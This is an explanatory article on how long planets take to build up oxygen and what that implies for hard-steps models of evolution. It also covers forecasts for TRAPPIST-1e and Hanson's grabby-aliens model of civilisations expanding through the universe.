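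A better test is how many lineages responded. If the environment was the obstacle, several groups that were already close to an innovation should make it once conditions allow. Complex multicellular bodies evolved in at least five groups of eukaryotes, including animals, land plants and fungi. This fits an environmental barrier better than a single lucky mutation, but it does not show that the barrier was oxygen.

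### Environmental windows

Mills and colleagues extend the argument about oxygen to the whole history of life. They propose that each major innovation had its own environmental window and that these windows opened one after another, so there may have been no hard steps.

Life had to wait for oceans and for the end of meteorite impacts large enough to sterilise the planet. Cyanobacteria may have had to wait for the sea to cool, since none living today grow above about 73°C. Some isotope evidence puts the early ocean above 70°C, though many climate models make it far cooler. Eukaryotes and animals needed oxygen. Humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's level, judging by the highest permanent settlements, so people could have lived on Earth for only about the last 9% of its history. On this view, humans appeared late because Earth became habitable for them only late in its history.

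This account has to explain the main biological evidence for hard steps, which is that oxygenic photosynthesis, the eukaryotic cell and several other innovations seem to have evolved only once. Biologists have usually taken this as a sign that these innovations were improbable. Mills and colleagues give three other possible explanations.

- **Lost evidence.** An innovation may have evolved several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out. The ancestor of plants and many algae acquired its photosynthetic organs by taking in a cyanobacterium more than a billion years ago, and this long looked like a unique event. Then biologists found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. It has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. Had it lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know.
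- **Competition.** The first lineage to succeed may fill the niche and leave no room for a second. Early cyanobacteria could have outcompeted any other microbes that were beginning to produce oxygen.
- **A changed environment.** An innovation may destroy the conditions that allowed it to arise. Life probably began in air without oxygen, and later filled that air with oxygen, so it could hardly begin again in the same way.

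These are good reasons not to infer that an innovation was improbable just because it happened once, but they are not evidence that the innovations were easy. Competition could explain why oxygenic photosynthesis did not evolve a second time even if its first appearance was very unlikely. Mills and colleagues say that they have not falsified the hard-steps model and are offering a testable alternative.

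Their alternative also requires the environmental changes to be likely. If the Great Oxidation Event was a fluke, it would be a geological hard step. They argue that it would probably have happened eventually once photosynthesis existed, and the Leeds model supports this. But a planet could have the wrong mass or composition from the start, and then oxygen might never accumulate. Having a suitable mass and composition would be a try-once step, a condition that a planet has only one chance to meet.

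### Oxygenation on other planets

The 2005 paper lists a planet's size, continents, composition and biosphere as influences on its oxygenation time. All of them affect the oxygen budget. For example, composition determines how much iron and sulphur there is to oxidise, and continents provide places where carbon can stay buried. Catling and his co-authors declined to say whether Earth oxygenated quickly or slowly, and Mills and colleagues agree that nobody knows. If Earth was slow, life on other planets may have reached our stage in much less time.

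A star's lifetime limits how long its planets have to oxygenate. Catling and his co-authors gave lifetimes of 10 billion years for the Sun, 18.4 billion for a slightly cooler K0 star and 45.7 billion for a still cooler K5 star. A planet that took ten times as long as Earth to oxygenate would still do so before a K5 star died, provided the planet stayed habitable.

Red dwarfs live even longer and make up about 80% of the stars in the Galaxy, but they give little of the light that photosynthesis uses. Soliz and Welsh considered the extreme case of the young Earth in the place of TRAPPIST-1e, a rocky planet about 40 light years away. That planet receives 65% as much energy from its star as Earth does from the Sun, but only 0.9% as much light at the wavelengths most photosynthesis uses.

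On Earth, they assume, 700 million years passed between the first oxygenic photosynthesis and the Great Oxidation Event. If oxygen production is proportional to usable light, and the light is measured in the same units for both planets, the same delay on TRAPPIST-1e would be

700 million years × 652 / 7.3 ≈ 63 billion years

where 652 is the figure for the early Earth, under a fainter Sun than today's. This is over four times the age of the universe, but Soliz and Welsh do not treat it as their best estimate. Some cyanobacteria use redder light, which makes 2.5 times as much of the star's output available. Those adapted to shade also produce oxygen efficiently in dim light and do badly in bright light. Using measurements of one such species, Soliz and Welsh arrive at 3 billion years for a Great Oxidation Event and more than 10 billion for an event like the Cambrian explosion. The star is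 about 7.6 billion years old, so the planet might have oxygen by now but probably not animals. They caution that this method largely ignores the shortage of light and could make the times up to 40 times too short.

All of these figures assume that the planet is otherwise identical to Earth, that life there evolves through similar stages at a similar pace, and that the star's flares do little harm. They also assume that the delay is inversely proportional to oxygen production, which is the most doubtful assumption. On Earth, nutrients limit photosynthesis more than light does. If the cooling or oxidation of the mantle determined the delay, dim light might lengthen it only a little, but if oxygen production never exceeded the sinks, oxygen would never accumulate.

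Soliz and Welsh conclude that it never would, but for a different reason. Bacteria whose photosynthesis makes no oxygen can use infrared light, so they would have 22 times as much usable light around this star. Soliz and Welsh expect them to crowd out the oxygen producers. They present this as a hypothesis. Its weakness is that these bacteria need hydrogen sulphide, iron or something similar in place of water, and could run short of it.

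In the same month, Jaziri and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result for the same planet. The star's ultraviolet light favours ozone, so in their model the ozone shield forms at a lower oxygen level than on Earth, and the runaway rise in oxygen begins 700 million years earlier, or at most about a billion. But they assume a biosphere that produces as much oxygen as Earth's, which Soliz and Welsh doubt. The results do not contradict each other, and neither is a full estimate of how long oxygenation would take, because Soliz and Welsh changed the supply of oxygen while Jaziri and colleagues changed its destruction in the air.

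### What telescopes could show

The hard-steps and environmental-window explanations lead to different forecasts for planets around other stars. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common, perhaps universal, on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson, who counts oxygenic photosynthesis among the likely hard steps, thinks astronomers may find planets with microbes but "will almost certainly not find" any with an oxygen-rich biosphere.

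Finding oxygen on a planet would not be enough to show that it has life, because oxygen can also form without life. Ultraviolet light can split water vapour, and if the hydrogen escapes, the oxygen remains. Ultraviolet light can also release oxygen from carbon dioxide. Jaziri and colleagues note that water loss during TRAPPIST-1e's first billion years could have supplied enough oxygen to set off a runaway rise there, though the same supply would not have been enough on Earth. Watson therefore recommends looking for methane as well. Oxygen and methane destroy each other, so finding both implies that something is constantly replenishing them. The Galileo spacecraft detected both gases when it observed Earth.

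Finding no oxygen would be harder to interpret. It could mean that photosynthesis rarely evolves, that oxygenation usually takes longer than it did on Earth, or that the planets have no life. Planets around red dwarfs might also receive too little usable light, so a lack of oxygen there would be weak evidence for Watson's forecast about planets in general.

No telescope has yet properly tested either forecast. In early 2026 astronomers were still trying to work out what atmospheres, if any, the TRAPPIST-1 planets have. Jaziri and colleagues simulated observations of an Earth-like TRAPPIST-1e with the James Webb Space Telescope, which studies a planet's air as the planet passes in front of its star. They found that 25 passes could be enough to detect ozone, a sign of oxygen, and that a secure detection would take about 50. An earlier study had estimated 172. The new figures are optimistic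 because they leave out the effects of starspots and other stellar activity and assume no more carbon dioxide than in Earth's air. The planet passes in front of its star every 6.1 days, so observing 50 passes would take at least ten months.

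## What the timing of evolution says about delays, hard steps and grabby aliens

Until telescopes can test these forecasts, the dates of events on Earth are the main evidence on how much of the wait for complex life was due to delays and how much to luck. Delays and hard steps can both be part of the explanation, but the longer the delays were, the fewer hard steps the dates suggest.

### Adding delays to Carter's model

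In Carter's model, each step can happen as soon as the previous one has. Watson added "forbidden" periods after some steps, during which the next step cannot occur. If these periods add up to Δ, only T − Δ of the habitable lifetime T is left for the hard steps. On planets where all n steps happen in time,

mean time of the last step = (nT + Δ) / (n + 1)

If humans arrived at this average time, t, then

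n = (t − Δ) / (T − t)

Watson uses a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years and places humans 80% of the way through it, at 4.56 billion years. With no delay, the number of hard steps, n, is 4. He estimates the delays at about 1.5 billion years: half a billion between the first oxygenic photosynthesis and the Great Oxidation Event, and at least a billion between the first eukaryotes and the upheavals that preceded large animals. This lowers n to about 2.7. Earth has 1.14 billion habitable years left, and each delay of that length lowers n by one.

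Watson counts the emergence of humans as a third hard step, after photosynthesis and the eukaryotic cell, because he sees no basic reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. With these three steps and his delays, the average dates would be 3.5 billion years ago for photosynthesis, 2.0 billion years ago for eukaryotes and 90 million years from now for humans. The rocks contain signs of brief rises in oxygen as far back as 2.9 billion years ago, and the oldest eukaryote fossils are about 1.65 billion years old. The fit is reasonable, but Watson knew these dates when he chose the steps and the delays.

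Watson does not try the full oxygenation time of 3.9 billion years as the delay. In his formula, it would give an n of about 0.6, less than one hard step. A delay that long would leave a period of 1.8 billion years, with humans appearing a little over a third of the way through it. A single hard step would happen halfway through on average, but it would be equally likely to happen at any point, so this result is still compatible with one hard step.

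It also overstates the effect of oxygen. If photosynthesis was a hard step, the wait for it to evolve was luck and does not count towards Δ. Evolution also continued while oxygen built up, and eukaryotes appeared long before the oxygenation time ended. Watson's 1.5 billion years is a better estimate of the delay, though it could also be too high. He cites Thomas Cavalier-Smith's argument that animal bodies were particularly difficult to evolve because they have many interdependent kinds of cell. If that was a hard step, it may have happened during what Watson counts as delay.

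How long land plants will last affects n as much as the delay does. If they last another 1.86 billion years, the most favourable case Graham and colleagues found, a delay of 1.5 billion years gives an n of only about 1.6, counting from the first liquid water.

### Hanson's case for hard steps

Mills and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) grants that any particular innovation might have waited for the right environment, because we know too little to rule this out. But he argues that their account leaves three facts unexplained: the major transitions are roughly evenly spaced, the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable is about as long as the gaps between them, and we see no sign of aliens.

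By his figures, life appeared about 0.4 billion years after it became possible on Earth, and ordinary life has about 1 billion years left. He considers the gaps between the major transitions roughly similar in length to these two periods, as Carter's model predicts. If each transition instead waited for its own change in the environment, there is no obvious reason for the gaps to be similar to one another or to the time left before the Sun becomes too bright for ordinary life.

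The even spacing is weak evidence for the hard-steps model, because it depends on which transitions one counts. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) notes that Hanson once listed nine critical steps between dead matter and interstellar travel, whereas Mills and colleagues identified five popular candidates for hard steps. Watson requires his candidates to be well spaced, so their spacing cannot count in favour of the model. Hard steps also do not produce regular gaps. With five hard steps in 6 billion years, the average gap is 1 billion years and the standard deviation is about 850 million, so gaps of 200 million and 2 billion years would both be unsurprising.

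It is harder to explain why we see no other civilisations with a delay alone, because a uniform delay would make civilisations appear later without making them rare. *How Special Is the Solar System?* (2018) estimates that about half the stars in the Milky Way's disk are older than the Sun. If every Earth-like planet oxygenated after 3.9 billion years and intelligent life reliably followed, civilisations on many of those planets would have had billions of years to spread.

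Hanson estimates that civilisations visible from far away arise about once per million galaxies. Without hard steps, this rarity would have to come from a very unlikely try-once step, meaning one that can't be retried after failure. Mills and colleagues expect detectable technology to be common on old enough Earth-like planets, so Hanson concludes that, on their view, either the obstacle still lies ahead of us or large-scale expansion is impossible.

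The astrophysicist David Kipping accepts something close to this. According to Hanson's *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, he thinks intelligence may be almost inevitable given a few billion years, but that civilisations like ours almost never expand across space. Hanson finds this hard to believe, because rough engineering calculations suggest that interstellar colonisation is possible and competition would favour it. He finds it easier to believe that Earth's conditions are very rare, or that early life usually gets stuck in a form it cannot escape.

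However, an empty sky is much weaker evidence about animals than about large, visible civilisations. The Galaxy could contain many planets with complex life and look just as it does now.

### If planets oxygenate at different speeds

Oxygenation times probably differ from planet to planet, which gives another possible explanation for the timing coincidences. The derivation below uses assumed oxygenation times, not measured ones.

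Let D be a planet's oxygenation time, and suppose that observers appear soon after it ends. They can appear only if D is shorter than the habitable lifetime T. Suppose also that, for values below T, the share of planets with an oxygenation time near D is proportional to D^(k−1). The chance that a planet succeeds is then proportional to

∫₀ᵀ D^(k−1) dD = T^k / k

Among planets where observers arrive within the habitable lifetime T, the probability density of arrival at time D is k × D^(k−1) / T^k, the same as for the last of k hard steps. With k = 4, observers arrive on average 80% of the way through the habitable lifetime, even though no biological step on these planets is improbable.

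Such a distribution could arise if oxygenation had several slow stages. Suppose there were three, such as the oxidation of the mantle and two later changes in the sea and air. If each stage independently took between zero and 50 billion years, with every duration equally likely, about one planet in 4,000 would finish all three within 5.7 billion years. On those planets, the stages would end at 1.4, 2.9 and 4.3 billion years on average, leaving another 1.4 billion. Three hard steps would produce the same even spacing and leave the same time at the end. The averages would also be the same if the three processes ran at once and complex life had to wait for them all.

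So neither the spacing nor the time remaining requires improbable biology. Both could instead result from Earth oxygenating unusually fast. Complex life would still be uncommon, but one planet in 4,000 is far too many to match Hanson's estimate of one civilisation per million galaxies. An average galaxy in his calculations has about 100 million stars, so if one star in a hundred had a suitable planet, his estimate would mean one success per trillion planets. The durations of the three stages would then have to range up to about 30 trillion years each, which is hard to believe of any geological process. Planets that can never oxygenate could make up some of the difference, but they would be failing a try-once step.

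Nobody knows the distribution of oxygenation times. If they cluster between 3 and 5 billion years, most Earth-like planets oxygenate while still habitable, and our arrival time is typical. Other distributions would make us unusual. For example, if oxygenation times were spread evenly across orders of magnitude, starting at 100 million years, only about 5.5% of the planets that oxygenate within a 5.7-billion-year habitable lifetime would do so in its last fifth.

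The astrophysicist Mario Livio (1999), in *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?*, made an earlier argument of this type, using differences between stars. Carter had assumed that the pace of evolution has nothing to do with the lifetime of the star. Livio pointed out that life on land needs an ozone layer, and ozone needs oxygen. In his model, the first oxygen comes from ultraviolet light splitting water vapour, a phase that he took to have lasted 2.4 billion years on Earth. Cooler stars emit less ultraviolet light, so this phase would last longer on their planets, and cooler stars also live longer. He derived the approximate relation

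evolution time / stellar lifetime ≈ 0.4 × (stellar lifetime / Sun's lifetime)^1.7

Long-lived stars are more common than short-lived ones. Most civilisations would therefore orbit the longest-lived stars around which evolution can finish in time, and would find that evolution had taken nearly as long as their star will last. The near match between evolution's duration on Earth and the Sun's lifetime would then not be evidence that civilisations are rare.

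Livio offered the relation only as an example of how the two times could be connected, and in *Cosmology and Life* he called it a "simple toy-model". He also noted that Carter's argument would apply again if evolution times varied enormously among planets of similar stars. The mechanism now looks doubtful, because nearly all of Earth's oxygen came from photosynthesis. The relation also conflicts with the advice of Catling and his co-authors to search around longer-lived stars, because it implies that a star that lives more than about 1.7 times as long as the Sun dies before its planets are ready.

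### The grabby-aliens model

The number of hard steps is also central to a model of how civilisations spread through the universe. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson define a grabby civilisation as one that expands fast, visibly changes the space it holds and prevents others from arising there. The model's three parameters are how often such civilisations arise, how fast they expand, and the power n by which the chance of one appearing grows with time.

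Hanson and his co-authors estimate the rate by treating our present date as a typical one for a grabby civilisation to begin. They infer the expansion speed from our not seeing any such civilisations. Slowly expanding ones would appear as large patches in the sky, but one expanding at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after its light did, leaving us little time to see it coming.

They estimate n from Earth's history. If e hard steps have occurred in a window of 5.4 billion years, the average gap should be 5.4 / (e + 1) billion years. The 1.1 billion years they think remain give e = 3.9, and the 0.4 billion years before life appeared give e = 12.5. The power n tends to be higher for a region the size of a galaxy than for a single planet, and they take n = 6 for such regions, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. In the resulting model, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50%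 of the universe, and we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

The grabby aliens model is meant to explain why we are here so early. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of roughly 2,000. If their planets stay habitable and the chance of advanced life grows as T^n, nearly all civilisations should arise on long-lived planets in the distant future. Hanson and his co-authors calculate that over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless n is below 3 and planets last less than 50 billion years. Grabby civilisations would explain our early arrival because they would eventually fill the universe, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have arisen early.

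Their detailed results are less extreme than the 99% figure. With n = 6 and planets lasting at most 10 billion years, some versions of the calculation place us about a tenth of the way through all arrivals. We fall consistently within the first 1% only when planets can last a trillion years or more, with exceptions at very low n if the model strongly favours heavier stars.

### How delays change the earliness puzzle

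Hanson and his co-authors note that a fixed delay shortens the time available for hard steps but keeps the power law, and that large delays would lower n. Subtracting Watson's 1.5 billion years from their 5.4-billion-year window reduces their two estimates of e from 3.9 and 12.5 to about 2.5 and 8.8. Subtracting 3.9 billion years reduces them to about 0.4 and 2.8.

With a delay Δ and n hard steps, the chance of success on a planet habitable for a time T is proportional to (T − Δ)^n. The table uses this formula to compare Earth, at 5.7 billion years, with a planet habitable for 50 billion years. The comparison assumes that both planets have the same delay and that the steps would still be hard over 50 billion years.

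| Total delay (billion years) | n that fits our arrival time | Chance on the longer-lived planet, compared with Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | About 5,900 times |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | About 710 times |
| 3.9 | 0.6 | About 6.5 times |

A long delay therefore makes our presence around a fairly short-lived star much less surprising, but only because it lowers n. If n is fixed, a delay makes our presence more surprising, because it uses up a larger share of a short lifetime than of a long one. With one hard step, the longer-lived planet has about 9 times Earth's chance without a delay and 26 times with a delay of 3.9 billion years. Even at the lowest n in the table, habitable planets around the many long-lived stars would produce most civilisations, and most of those would arise after us.

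Tristan Cook, who replicated and extended the model, argued that its combination of a large n with very long-lived planets does not fit our situation. He imagined equal numbers of planets lasting 5 and 100 billion years. With more hard steps, nearly all observers would live on the long-lived planets, so our appearance on a short-lived one after 4.5 billion years overwhelmingly favours n = 1. He also objected that Hanson and his co-authors infer n by comparing us with observers on planets that last as long as Earth, but judge how early we are by comparing us with observers on planets of every lifetime.

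In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson accepts the calculation but thinks it restates his own point that, without a deadline, one must assume either few hard steps or short-lived planets. A grabby deadline removes most of the advantage that long-lived planets would otherwise have. Hanson also objects that the priors in Cook's main analysis favour few hard steps and short planet lifetimes, with a median n of 0, 1 or 3 depending on the version. Cook's full model treats the total delay as a separate unknown, but his simple example with two kinds of planet leaves delays out. Watson's delays strengthen the case for taking a low n seriously, because they give a reason for it that doesn't depend on how typical we are.

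The grabby-aliens model requires the chance of success to rise steeply with time, but not necessarily because of hard steps. Varied oxygenation times could produce the same power law, which partly answers Kipping's objection that nobody has shown the hard-steps model to be true. But with varied oxygenation times, the rise would stop once enough time had passed for most planets to have oxygenated, so planets lasting trillions of years might have little advantage over those lasting tens of billions.

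Our early arrival would be less puzzling still if planets around red dwarfs could not support beings like us. This is Kipping's preferred explanation, and *How Special Is the Solar System?* reports work suggesting that many of these planets lose their atmospheres. Hanson and his co-authors reply that such arguments assume a path much like Earth's. They point out that ocean worlds are common and would avoid most of the usual problems, such as flares and the loss of plate tectonics. They also show that to explain our early arrival this way, small stars must be almost entirely unsuitable, not just somewhat less suitable.

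Oxygen might do that, if red dwarfs give too little usable light for their planets ever to oxygenate. The 2005 argument for oxygen rests on chemistry that is the same everywhere, so it is less open to the objection that it assumes an Earth-like path. Ocean worlds might also be slow to oxygenate, because they lack continents where carbon can stay buried. But the estimates for red dwarfs disagree widely, and even if red dwarfs were ruled out, slightly brighter stars would remain. If the longest planetary lifetime is a K5 star's 45.7 billion years and n is Watson's 2.7, both conditions for escaping the 99% claim are just met. We would still be early, because Hanson and his co-authors place us within about the first eighth of all arrivals even with n = 2 and a limit of 20 billion years.
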